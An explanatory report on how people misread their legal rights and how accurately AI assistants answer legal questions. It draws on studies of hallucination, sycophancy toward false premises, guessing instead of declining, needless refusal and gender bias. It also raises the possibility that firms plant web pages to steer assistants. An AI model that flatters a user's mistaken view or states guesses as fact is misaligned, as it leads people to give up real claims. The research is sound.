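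Furth-Matzkin proposes that regulators require landlords to choose from a few approved leases that set out tenants' most important rights in plain language. This would also help anyone who shows a lease to an AI assistant, because the assistant would have a correct text to work from.

### Workers and non-compete clauses

Employment contracts provide similar evidence, with higher stakes. A non-compete clause bars a worker who leaves a job from joining or starting a rival business for a set time, often within a set area. Most American states have traditionally decided case by case whether to enforce these clauses, and a few, including California, enforce almost none of them. Starr, Prescott and Bishara (2021), in *Noncompete Agreements in the U.S. Labor Force*, estimated that about 18% of American workers had one, and found the clauses common even in states whose courts would not enforce them.

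An employer can benefit from an unenforceable non-compete if workers believe it is binding. Prescott and Starr (2024) found that employees tend to think even clearly unenforceable non-competes are binding, including their own. This mistake probably leads people to turn down better jobs, and it makes them think their employer is more likely to sue. Starr's (2023) overview for policymakers, *Noncompete Clauses*, also describes how these clauses deter workers from changing jobs even where no court would uphold them.

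Prescott and Starr then told workers whether their non-compete was enforceable, much as Furth-Matzkin told tenants the law on repairs. The workers' beliefs became more accurate, but the clause still affected whether they would consider working for a competitor. The tenants, by contrast, almost stopped giving up their claims once they knew the law.

The difference may come from what each group risked. A tenant who asks for $200 risks an unpleasant phone call, while a worker who joins a rival firm risks a lawsuit. In the United States each side usually pays its own lawyer, so a worker can win the case and still owe a lot in legal fees. Furth-Matzkin cites a similar result from the law professor Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, whose participants were reluctant to go to court over a contract even when they knew that the clause against them was legally doubtful.

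Correct information is likely to help most when people can assert a right with little expense or risk, such as by writing to a landlord or asking for a refund. Many of the questions people ask chatbots are about rights like these. But a worker who is correctly told to ignore a non-compete may still be afraid to change jobs.

### Who could shape an AI answer for their own benefit?

Landlords and employers write the documents people consult about their rights, and they profit when people misunderstand those rights. AI assistants could give similar opportunities to the companies that run them and to anyone whose web pages they read. So far, there is much more evidence of ordinary error than of deliberate manipulation.

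The best-known case of a company's chatbot misleading a customer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. According to the site's chatbot, the airline offered reduced fares to bereaved travellers, and people who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the date the ticket was issued. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for about C$1,640 in total and applied for the reduction six days after the death.

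The airline refused. Its actual policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow claims after travel. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada still would not pay and argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

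Moffatt won on the ground of negligent misrepresentation, which occurs when a business carelessly gives a customer inaccurate information and the customer loses money by reasonably relying on it. The tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the website was reliable and another was not, or should have had to check one against the other. It ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

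The Air Canada decision establishes, at least for this tribunal, that a company cannot disclaim responsibility for its chatbot's statements. The tribunal's decisions do not bind courts in British Columbia or elsewhere. The case does not show a company using a chatbot to deprive customers of their rights, because the chatbot's mistake favoured the customer and concerned the airline's own policy, not the law. The conversation also took place a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked.

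A chatbot's mistake would be much harder to notice if it understated the customer's rights. Moffatt discovered the error because the airline refused to pay. If a shop's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that faulty goods are not refundable, the customer may simply accept it, and no tribunal will hear of it. The absence of such cases is therefore weak evidence that the mistake is rare. If people respond to these chatbots as Furth-Matzkin's tenants responded to the lease, a company would have a reason to leave such errors uncorrected, just as some landlords leave old clauses in their forms. This is a reasonable fear, but none of the evidence described here shows a company doing it.

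A general-purpose assistant often relies on what others publish, including when it recommends lawyers, even though it isn't selling goods for a particular shop. *UK justice charity warns against taking AI’s advice on law firms* (So, 2026) describes tests by Edward Romain, the founder of the charity Blind Justice UK. Romain asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for the best firms in Doncaster, England, for conveyancing, the legal work of buying and selling property. All three put the same firm at the top, and the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, had penalised it.

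When Romain asked about Maidenhead, Claude suggested a firm that the regulator had closed seven months earlier. When he asked whether a firm in Norwich was a good choice, none of the chatbots mentioned that the regulator had fined it for failing to replace clients' money. The chatbots drew on Google listings and review sites, not the regulator's decisions. They reported disciplinary records when Romain asked for them directly, but few people looking for a solicitor would think to ask.

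Romain made only a handful of queries, and one charity's examples cannot show how often assistants recommend a bad firm. Blind Justice UK also has a cause to promote, since it wants the regulator to publish more. Law Gazette reports that the charity has separately campaigned for data on thousands of complaints that the regulator closed at an early stage. But the examples are easy to check, and they show that an assistant can put a closed firm at the top of its list. That is a serious mistake, since a buyer may be about to send the firm a deposit for a house.

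So's account doesn't suggest that the firms tried to influence the chatbots, but they could. Firms write their own websites, can ask satisfied clients for reviews, and have reason to learn which pages assistants read. The same method might work on statements of the law. A landlords' association could publish a page confidently stating that tenants must pay for repairs, and an assistant that finds it could repeat the claim to a tenant who doesn't know who wrote it. A tenant reading a lease at least knows that it comes from the landlord. No experiment described here has tested whether such a page would change an assistant's answer, or whether the tenant would believe it.

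Blind Justice UK wants the Solicitors Regulation Authority to release its sanctions as open data that computers can read, and to stop removing decisions from its website after three years. It also wants AI developers to have their assistants check the regulator's register before recommending a firm. The first proposal would be cheap and would help people who use search engines as well as those who ask chatbots.

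## How often are AI answers to legal questions wrong?

Published error rates for AI answers about the law range from under 1% to 88%. Most of that spread comes from differences in the questions, the age of the models and how researchers marked the answers. Current assistants usually get the main rule right when a question is common and includes the jurisdiction. They are less reliable on local law, recent changes and exceptions, and they often cite the wrong source even when they state the rule correctly.

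### Questions about court cases

The highest error rates are also the oldest. In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Magesh and colleagues tested four models that the public was using in 2023. They distinguish three kinds of hallucination. A model may contradict text the user gave it, such as a judgment it is summarising. It may depart from its training text, which a lawyer looking for a new argument might welcome. Or it may misstate facts about the world, including what the law is. They measured only this third kind, because people who need to know the law cannot tolerate such errors.

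"Large Legal Fictions" tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 with more than 800,000 queries about American federal court cases. The queries covered fourteen kinds of question about a sample of 5,000 cases from each level of the courts: the district courts, which hold trials, the courts of appeals and the Supreme Court. For nine kinds of question, such as which court decided a case or who wrote the majority opinion, the study compared the replies with databases of court records. It did not count a model as wrong for declining to answer.

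No database records the answers to questions such as "What is the central holding of this case?" For these questions, the researchers asked a model the same thing twice, at a setting that lets its replies vary, and had GPT-4 judge whether the replies contradicted each other. If they did, at least one had to be false. The method misses any mistake that a model repeats, so the resulting rates are minimums.

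On the questions with a recorded answer, GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time, GPT-3.5 69% and Llama 2 88%. When GPT-4 gave two accounts of a case's central holding, they contradicted each other for 60 of 100 sampled Supreme Court cases and 83 of 100 sampled appeals court cases. When the researchers asked whether one Supreme Court decision agreed with another, the models did little better than chance. They also often accepted false premises in the questions.

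The models were generally most accurate about the decisions that people write about most. GPT-4 always named the right court for Supreme Court cases, because the citation in the question identifies the court, but it named the wrong one for 49% of appeals court cases and 83% of district court cases. Among the regional appeals courts, the models did best on those that cover California and New York and worse on those in the middle of the country. Within the Supreme Court, errors fell sharply for the most prominent tenth of cases and were most common for very old and very new cases. Most litigants never reach the Supreme Court, and the models did worst on the district courts, where federal cases begin.

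### Adding a legal database

Companies that sell research tools to lawyers were telling customers that retrieval had dealt with hallucinations. In 2024, an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, claimed that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero" in one product. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested claims of this kind by putting more than 200 legal research questions to Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products (Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI) and, for comparison, GPT-4. The researchers wrote the questions, ran the tests in May 2024 and reviewed the answers by hand.

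They marked each answer for correctness, meaning whether it was true and responded to the question, and for groundedness, meaning whether the sources it cited supported it. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if it wrongly claimed that a source supported it. They counted refusals as incomplete, along with true answers that cited no source.

By this measure, Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions and Westlaw's tool on 33%. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*, an overview for law librarians and lawyers, gives GPT-4's rate in the same test as 43%. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and Westlaw's tool 42%. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions and hallucinated on at least 17%, so fewer than a quarter of its answers could have been accurate.

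Individual mistakes show why searching a legal database did not prevent errors. Westlaw's tool cited a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist. Lexis+ AI gave a constitutional test for abortion laws that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. A search for similar wording can easily bring up a rule from the wrong state or an earlier year, because the wording may be nearly identical. Magesh and colleagues add that a model may repeat a general rule that appeared often in its training text, even when the retrieved page contains an exception to it.

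### Why those rates do not apply to a tenant's deposit

Both studies describe systems that their makers have long since replaced, and both used questions unlike those the public asks. The name of the judge who wrote an obscure appeal decision may appear only once or twice in a model's training text, and the model can't work it out from the question. The California rule on returning tenants' deposits appears on a great many pages, from government guides to letting agents' blogs, and most of them agree. A model can therefore do very badly on case citations and well on deposits. It can also describe a famous ruling perfectly and be wrong about a town's rent rules.

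*Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) used questions much closer to what people ask. The researchers took 100 real problems from a legal advice forum on Reddit, 25 each on housing, employment and family and 25 on crime and traffic, and removed anything that showed where the person lived. In late 2024 they put every problem to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro three times, as if it had happened in Los Angeles, London or Sydney. Each model had to answer, cite a law and summarise it. Two qualified lawyers then looked up the law and compared it with the summary.

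| City | Any error in the cited law | Serious error |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% |
| London | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% |

One of the Los Angeles problems was about a deposit that a landlord had not returned after 45 days. The model correctly replied that the landlord had 21 days and summarised the law properly, but it cited subsection (g)(1) of the statute when the rule is in (h)(1), so the lawyers recorded a minor error. The tenant would have lost nothing. The lawyers graded the citation and the summary, not the answer itself, so people probably got the right answer more often than the first column suggests. The second column is a better guide to the risk, and its figures are still high.

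Housing had the highest error rate of the four areas, at 65% across the three cities, and employment the lowest, at 44%. The Sydney results suggest a reason. The models made errors 39% of the time when they cited Australia's national Fair Work Act, but in all 32 cases when they cited the New South Wales tenancy statute. Curran and colleagues suggest that models do better on laws with more text online, which favours big jurisdictions like California (39 million people) over smaller ones like New South Wales (about 8 million), although they did not test this. If they are right, renters in small states or countries should expect worse answers than these.

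### What newer models get right

Models from 2026 are far better at recognising the correct rule. *CrossLex* (August 2026) is a benchmark covering the law of three jurisdictions. When the question named the jurisdiction and the model had to select the right legal conclusion, GPT-5.6 was correct 99.6% of the time, Claude 4.8 98.3%, and DeepSeek's V4, an open model, 84.8%. GPT-5.6 and Claude 4.8 did much worse on citations, each scoring only about 60 out of 100 on a scale that combines the share of cited sources that were right with the share of right sources that were cited.

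The models also differed greatly in how well they matched each conclusion to its jurisdiction. Claude 4.8 matched every conclusion correctly in 86.9% of cases and GPT-5.6 in 43.7%. A model can give several correct rules but assign them to the wrong jurisdictions, which would hurt a tenant who hasn't mentioned where she lives.

Choosing among ready-made answers is also easier than writing one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, without web search, on 1,042 questions written by Colombian law students and lawyers and reviewed by specialists. On the 305 multiple-choice questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 90.5% right, Claude Opus 4.5 got 86.9% and GPT-5.4 got 85.9%. On the other 737, which required written answers, no model scored above 0.45 out of 1.

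Two AI models compared each written answer with an expert's and gave partial credit for matching points, so an answer could lose marks for leaving out a detail or adding something the expert had not mentioned. The score therefore doesn't mean that 55% of the answers were wrong. It is better for ranking models, and the ranking held up when lawyers marked a sample without knowing which model wrote each answer. Another AI judge checked the laws cited in answers to 350 of the questions, with more worrying results. It found that only about half were correct, and the rest were the wrong law for the point or did not exist.

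Manrique and colleagues also scored how directly each answer addressed the question. Models that scored higher on directness tended to be less accurate, so an answer that seems to fit the question closely is not more likely to be right for that reason.

Most people now use assistants that can search the web, and Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested one. In July 2025 the company, which evaluates AI systems, put 200 American legal research questions to ChatGPT and three products for lawyers. An answer counted as accurate only if it was substantively correct and contained no incorrect elements. LLRX reports that ChatGPT, with web search on, was accurate 80% of the time and the legal products between 78% and 81%. Accuracy fell by 14 points on questions that required a survey of the law in many states. The questions came from private practice and were harder than most of what the public asks, and ChatGPT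 has improved since. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major company took part and then refused to have its results published, so the figures for legal products may overstate the industry's accuracy.

### Tests of everyday questions

Consumer bodies have asked AI tools simpler questions and found many mistakes. Which?'s *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice* describes a September 2025 test in which the British consumer group asked six AI tools 40 common questions about money, law, health and diet, and consumer rights and travel. Its experts, including staff from its legal and money helplines, marked the answers. Perplexity scored highest at 71%, followed by Google's AI Overviews (70%), Gemini (69%), Copilot (68%), ChatGPT (64%) and Meta AI (55%).

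These percentages combine accuracy with relevance, clarity, usefulness and "ethical responsibility", which includes whether an answer warned people to see a professional. They therefore don't show how many answers were correct, and an entirely correct answer would lose marks if it lacked that warning. Which? did not publish a separate score for the legal questions. In another test, on money, it gave accuracy scores, which ranged from 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67% for Gemini. The experts' examples are more useful than the total scores because they show what kinds of mistakes the tools made, and several concern the law.

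Which? also surveyed 4,189 adults in the same month. About one in eight said they always or often relied on AI for legal advice. Nearly half of those who searched the web with AI trusted the results to a great or reasonable extent.

Larger tests use official guidance as the answer key. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) consists of questions and answers generated from gov.uk, the UK government website. It splits each reply into factual claims, checks each claim, and records whether the model declined to answer. The Open Data Institute (ODI), which presents the benchmark, says it has more than 22,000 questions and ran 11 models on it. The ODI found that both large and small models could do the job, but that the quality of their answers varied a great deal, with a long tail of poor ones. An average score doesn't show these poor answers, and the people who get them have no way of knowing that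 they are poor.

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports on a test by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, which asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026 and marked the answers by hand. Many answers were reliable, but some chatbots gave outdated information as current, and several stated a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied throughout. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter identification and asylum support, so the test didn't specifically measure the accuracy of legal answers.

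The most recent comparison on renting is also the weakest. *AI tools provide inconsistent rental property advice* (Loc, 2026) reports that the estate agency 1st Avenue found that three major AI platforms gave different guidance on costs, tenancy rules and safety checks. The agency has an interest in showing that renters still need estate agents, though its finding fits with Full Fact's.

### The mistakes that cost people most

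An accuracy rate counts a miscited subsection the same as an error that leads someone to miss a court deadline. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate minor errors from serious ones, using a new benchmark on renting in New South Wales. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, answered the questions using retrieved documents, and two legal experts marked its answers to 300 of them. The model reached the right outcome on 82.3% of these questions, but 20.7% of its answers contained at least one serious failure, such as a rule from the wrong jurisdiction, a deadline or sum of money that no source supported, a dangerous omission, or a definite answer where the system should have asked for a missing fact. Only 58.7% of the answers passed on every count.

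Liang and colleagues then added safeguards. The system checked that each document applied to the user's type of tenancy, compared its claims with its sources, and could ask a question, decline or refer the person elsewhere. Serious failures dropped to 5.7% of answers, while accuracy rose only to 84.0%, which was not a statistically significant increase. Comparing accuracy alone would have made the safeguards look nearly useless. The 20.7% figure shouldn't be taken as the rate for today's leading assistants, which run on much larger models, but the distinction between wrong and harmful answers applies to them too.

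For a question like "Can my landlord keep my deposit?", the most likely harmful mistake is giving the law of the wrong place. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) found that chatbots infer the user's jurisdiction partly from the language of the question, and can get it wrong even when the answer is fluent. A Polish speaker in Leeds who asks in Polish could get a good summary of Polish law. The assistant can easily prevent this by asking which place the user means. The user could also name the place, but someone who doesn't know that the law varies has no reason to.

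Errors from outdated law are harder for users to prevent. LLRX describes a law school exam on which OpenAI's o3 applied a doctrine about deference to government agencies that the Supreme Court had overruled in June 2024, a month after the model's training data ended. Web search helps if it finds the new rule.

A person who misses a legal deadline can lose a good claim. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives an invented example in which a tenant writes that her landlord won't repair the heating. In the bad reply, the model tells her she generally has 30 days to file a housing claim. She hasn't said where she lives, so the model has no basis for any number. The paper also faults a reply that refuses to discuss housing law at all, because a useful answer was available.

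Most of the legal mistakes that Which? describes come from leaving out exceptions. When its researchers asked about slow broadband, ChatGPT, Google's AI Overviews and Meta AI all missed that the code allowing customers to leave is voluntary and that some providers have not signed it. AI Overviews and Meta AI also claimed that people could leave any contract without a penalty. Copilot wrongly stated that passengers are always entitled to a full refund for a cancelled or delayed flight. Gemini advised withholding money from a builder who does a bad job, but Which? warns that this could put the customer in breach of contract.

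These errors overstated the customer's rights. Other answers understated them by suggesting that airlines owe compensation only when a problem is directly their fault. Few passengers would discover that mistake.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

A wrong answer does less harm if the assistant admits that it is unsure, and leading models differ widely in how often they do so. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this with a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the firm reports the share on which the model gave a false answer instead of declining. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), the share was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The firm's October post, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum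 effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

The firm calls this the "hallucination rate", which is easily mistaken for the share of all answers that are false. Suppose two models each answer 70% of questions correctly. If one guesses wrong on 59% of the rest, about 18% of all its answers are false. If the other guesses wrong on 11% of the rest, about 3% are. The second model leaves many more questions unanswered, which may annoy a tenant, but the tenant can then ask someone else. The test is not specifically about law, and web search should reduce how often a model has to guess.

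Users have few ways to tell when an answer is a guess. According to LLRX's summary of Dahl and colleagues, a confident tone does not indicate accuracy. Asking again may help a little. Curran and colleagues gave each model every problem ten times and found that the more often a model repeated the identical reply, the less likely that reply was to be wrong. A person who asks the same question in a few new chats and gets different deadlines has good reason to check further.

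Disagreement between assistants is a useful warning that an answer may be wrong, but agreement proves little because they often make the same mistakes. In the Colombian test, when several models missed a multiple-choice question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, which was worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, although at least one model had the right answer to 98.4%.

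### Are the alternatives any better?

People without a lawyer also ask friends, search the web and read their lease, and these sources are sometimes wrong too, as are lawyers. Vals AI gave the same 200 questions to four AI products and to American lawyers experienced in legal research, who worked without AI. The lawyers scored 69% overall, and all four products scored higher. LLRX compares that 69% with ChatGPT's 80% for accuracy, but the two figures measure different things, because accuracy makes up only half of the overall score. Legal Cheek's *AI beats lawyers at legal research study finds* (2025) reports that the lawyers beat the AI tools by an average of nine percentage points on the more complex questions. These were professional research tasks under test conditions, and a lawyer with a real client could ask about the facts before answering.

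LLRX also describes a randomised trial by Schwarcz and colleagues with 127 law students. Students who used a legal tool with retrieval made roughly as many hallucination-type errors as those who worked without AI, so people who write about the law unaided evidently misdescribe their sources too. Students who used OpenAI's o1-preview, a model with no retrieval, produced better analysis but more false statements.

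Friends are probably much worse than lawyers at answering legal questions. A friend with no legal training knows about as much law as the average member of the public, who did little better than guessing in the English and Welsh panel survey and much worse on consumer rights. An assistant that gets four out of five such questions right is a better source than most friends, especially on consumer rights. It may not be better than a trained adviser at a charity, who can ask to see any letter the person has received and will usually know the local rules. None of the tests described here included such advisers, so we don't know how much worse off a person is asking a chatbot instead.

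The nearest comparison for web search is Furth-Matzkin's experiment with the leaking roof. About three quarters of the people who searched were right if their lease did not mention liability, but only about half were right if it contained the unenforceable clause. A current assistant would probably do better than the first group on a well-known rule about repairs. It is less clear that it would help the second group as much, because those tenants started with a false idea of the law, and an assistant has to work from whatever the tenant types.

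## What happens when the question contains a legal mistake?

Assistants often answer a question that contains a legal mistake without pointing out the mistake. A tenant who misunderstands the law can get a fluent answer based on her misunderstanding, even from a model that would have stated the rule correctly if she had asked for it. Newer models seem to do this less than those of 2023, but they still do it.

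Some questions contain a false premise, a mistaken assumption that the asker treats as settled. "How much of my deposit can my landlord keep for worn carpet?" assumes that the landlord can keep any. Other questions are worded to seek agreement, which encourages sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* gives the example of someone who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. The usual limit is 30 days, but it is 60 when a federal agency is a party. A person who asks on day 40 and is told the limit is 30 would give up an appeal they could still bring.

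A question can also mislead by leaving things out. Many people don't mention the jurisdiction, and many omit decisive facts because they don't know those facts matter. Someone who asks about a dismissal may not mention that she complained about unpaid overtime the week before, which could make an otherwise lawful firing unlawful.

### Asking about things that never happened

Dahl and colleagues tested how 2023-era models answered questions with false premises about real federal cases and judges. Some questions asked about a judge's dissent (a written disagreement with the court's decision) in a case where that judge had not dissented. Others asked for the year in which the Supreme Court overruled a decision that it has never overruled. A model passed if it did not supply the requested information, whatever the reason. The table shows how often each model answered as if the false premise were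 true.

| Model | False dissent, Supreme Court | False dissent, appeals courts | False overruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69% | 84% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34% | 41% | 82% |
| PaLM 2 | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 2 | 0% | 2% | 3% |

GPT-4 gave the most accurate answers about the cases overall, but it was twice as likely as GPT-3.5 to describe a nonexistent dissent. Llama 2's excellent score is misleading because the model often answered that the real case or judge did not exist. When asked whether a genuine Supreme Court case was real, Llama 2 was wrong 30% of the time.

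The test does not show whether a model had the correct information about who dissented and accepted the false premise anyway, or lacked that information. The false dissent is also entirely invented, while a tenant's mistake usually has some truth in it, since the clause she is worried about really is in her lease. But both cases involve a conflict that Dahl and colleagues identified, in which a model cannot be faithful to both the prompt and the law because the prompt is wrong about the law.

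### Clients who have the law wrong

*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent test in law. Twenty-five legal experts wrote two versions of each fact in 461 court cases from China and the United States, one as the client believed it and one as the court found it. The two versions conflicted for about 69% of the facts. An AI program then played the client, speaking only from the client's beliefs. Each of 26 models could interview this client for up to ten turns before writing a legal memo. Other AI models marked the memos against the court's findings, and human experts agreed with 95.5% of a sample of the marks.

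GPT-5.5 came first, collecting 84% of the facts but handling only 58% of them correctly in its memo. It addressed 54% of the legal points that the experts considered necessary. Claude Opus 4.7 collected 73% of the facts, handled 53% correctly and addressed 35% of the legal points. The researchers take it as a sign of sycophancy when a model collects far more facts than it interprets correctly, because the model has accepted the client's story without testing it.

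In one case, a client in a dispute over performance pay believed that the employer had underpaid wages. Claude Opus 4.6 gathered 95% of the facts and made only claims that the interview supported, but it scored 10% for interpreting the facts and zero on the legal issues. It had adopted the client's theory before checking whether any contract or company policy promised the bonus. A memo can therefore match everything the client said and still rest on the wrong legal theory.

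The models did worse with clients who deferred to them or were reluctant to talk than with cooperative ones. Clients who argued back lowered the models' performance much less. This is a problem for people who know little law and assume that the assistant knows better than they do.

Sycophancy did not cause every lost mark, because a model can also misread a case through lack of skill. Testing the models on the same cases with clients who understood the law would have separated the two causes, but the study did not do this. GPT-5.5 is also no longer OpenAI's newest model.

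### How wording, tasks and documents affect the answer

Most research on how a question's wording affects AI answers has been done outside law. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested 21 ways of phrasing a user's claim on 14 models and found that all of them were swayed to some degree, most strongly by claims that were stated confidently or credited to an outside source. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) found that six models agreed more with a view when the question leaned towards it. In *BrokenMath* (2025), which asked models to prove false mathematical statements, even GPT-5 produced a "proof" 28.5% of the time. More capable models tended to do this less, and larger models in the claim-framing study also resisted wrong opinions better, so the problem has probably shrunk since these studies.

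The type of request also matters. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) reports that models are less likely to correct factual errors when users ask for help with routine tasks. A person who wants a letter drafted, for example, has not asked whether the letter makes sense. *ELEPHANT* (2025) points out that requests for personal advice often state no belief, so the mistake is implicit in the user's story and the model has no obvious claim to correct.

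Models can also be misled by documents that misstate the law. For *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how European Union laws affect one another. They gave models the relevant legal texts, then altered those texts, for instance by changing a date or the scope of a rule. Although the instructions allowed the models to disregard anything that seemed misleading, they relied too heavily on the altered texts, and the larger models were more easily misled.

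Larger models may therefore be less likely to accept a user's mistaken opinion but more likely to accept a mistake in an official-looking text. If this holds for today's assistants, a tenant who pastes in her lease is at more risk than one who only says what she thinks it means. It may not hold, because the models in this test were small or are now old, and a model has little chance of spotting a changed date in an obscure regulation. The rule that a Massachusetts landlord cannot disclaim negligence is much easier to find.

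### Why training can produce agreement

Companies train assistants partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare replies, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and further training pushes the assistant towards replies that would score well. But raters may not know the law. A rater who believes in common-law marriage will probably prefer a reply that confirms that belief, and many such ratings make the assistant more agreeable.

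Molfetta and colleagues give this explanation, and *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) describes it as a common one. The second paper also warns of a risk specific to law, that a model told to act for one side may leave out legally relevant information that doesn't suit that side. A defence lawyer does this deliberately, but someone who types "help me win against my landlord" doesn't know what the model has left out.

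*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which measures sycophancy at successive stages of training, disputes the usual account that it comes from people's ratings of models' answers. Another plausible cause is the text that models learn from, where people who reply to a question usually accept its assumptions. Companies could have lawyers rate the legal answers, but that would help less if the habit comes from something other than ratings.

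### Facts that people leave out

In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much people omit when they ask for legal help. They gave 16 Chinese students, half of them studying law, two minutes to read the facts of a real court case. The students then wrote to a legal assistant from memory, as if they were the person suing. The outcome of each case depended on two details. The law students included both in 79% of their requests and the other students in 56%, although the requests were similar in length.

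People remember their own disputes better than a case they read for two minutes, so this may overstate the problem. Unlike the students, they also have reasons to hide things. *PLawBench* (2026) notes that people seeking legal help sometimes conceal unfavourable facts.

The researchers then gave incomplete requests to three models. In only 7% of cases, GPT-5.4 told the user that information was missing. In another 32%, it explained how the answer would change with the missing facts, which is also a good reply. But in 41% it simply predicted the result, and in 20% it gave general advice that ignored the missing facts.

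In one request, a farmer described a quarrel with a neighbour over sheep. The police had mediated and both sides had signed a document, but days later the neighbour took 500 bundles of cornstalks. Kimi K2.5 replied, "Yes, you can absolutely sue her", and explained how to file the case. It did not ask what the document said, though the document may have given the neighbour the cornstalks.

An obvious remedy is for the assistant to ask questions. In a larger experiment on 432 cases, Zhang, Li and colleagues told newer models to ask one question at a time if they needed more facts, and an AI program answered as the client. They scored how well each model's predictions matched the court's decisions, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

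| Model | Without asking | After up to three rounds of questions | With all the key facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.59 |

Asking questions recovered between about a quarter and two fifths of the performance lost because of missing facts. In a separate comparison, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.39 after questions that failed to bring out those facts, worse than if it had asked nothing. Even when the researchers required it to ask, it asked no useful questions in 26% of cases. The simulated clients were cooperative and the law was Chinese, so these figures are only a rough guide to what an American tenant would get.

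Asking questions also carries a risk when the subject is sensitive. Lawyers who reviewed immigration conversations for *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* found that chatbots collected too little about people's situations and goals. Some of the resulting advice would have made migrants more visible to officials trying to deport them. At other times the chatbots asked for sensitive information they did not need, and the companies that receive it do not owe users a lawyer's duty of confidentiality.

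### Details that should make no difference

Czech law on the care of children after a divorce is neutral between mothers and fathers. *Gender Bias in LLMs* (Harašta, Vašina and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI answers are also neutral. The researchers described a divorcing couple to four models and asked how the parents should divide the children's time. In each version, one parent had one of nine problems, such as heavy drinking or violence towards the other parent. The parents were called either "Adam" and "Eve" or "Parent1" and "Parent2", and each model answered every version 20 times.

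Averaged over the nine problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the parent with the problem 31% of the parenting time if that parent was Adam and 49% if it was Eve. With neutral labels, the figures were 32% and 35%. The neutral comparison is needed because the second parent had also taken parental leave and earned less, which might justify some difference. GPT-5 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 favoured Eve by three to eight points, but Llama's gap was just as large with neutral labels.

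The most striking result may be partly an error. When the problem was violence towards the other parent, Claude Haiku gave Adam 27% and Eve 68%, compared with about 30% for either parent under neutral labels. Since 68% is close to the roughly 70% left for the other parent under neutral labels, the model may sometimes have reported the wrong parent's share. The researchers call their findings preliminary, did not test them for statistical significance, and used mostly small models.

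If the pattern is real, a mother and father could describe the same facts to the same assistant and end up expecting different court rulings. The father might then settle for less time with the children than a judge would give him. Either parent can check for this by asking again with neutral labels instead of "mother" and "father".

### One leaking roof, three questions

Suppose the Massachusetts tenant from Furth-Matzkin's experiments asks an assistant about her ruined television. Her lease excuses the landlord from all liability, but that clause has no effect if the landlord's negligence caused the damage. What a good answer has to do depends on how she asks, even though the law stays the same.

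She might ask neutrally, "Rain came through my ceiling and broke my TV. Does my landlord have to pay?" To answer correctly, the assistant should explain that this depends on the state and on whether the landlord knew about the leak and failed to act. It should ask where she lives and whether she had reported the leak. It should also mention that a lease clause excusing the landlord may not be valid, because otherwise she may find the clause later and give up.

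Or she might assume that the clause is valid: "My lease in Boston says the landlord isn't liable for water damage, so where can I get a TV repaired cheaply?" She has not asked about the law, but a correct answer has to tell her, before it gets to repair shops, that in Massachusetts the clause does not protect a negligent landlord. The question to ask is whether the landlord knew about the leak before the damage. If the assistant only lists repair shops, she could lose $200 even if everything it says is accurate.

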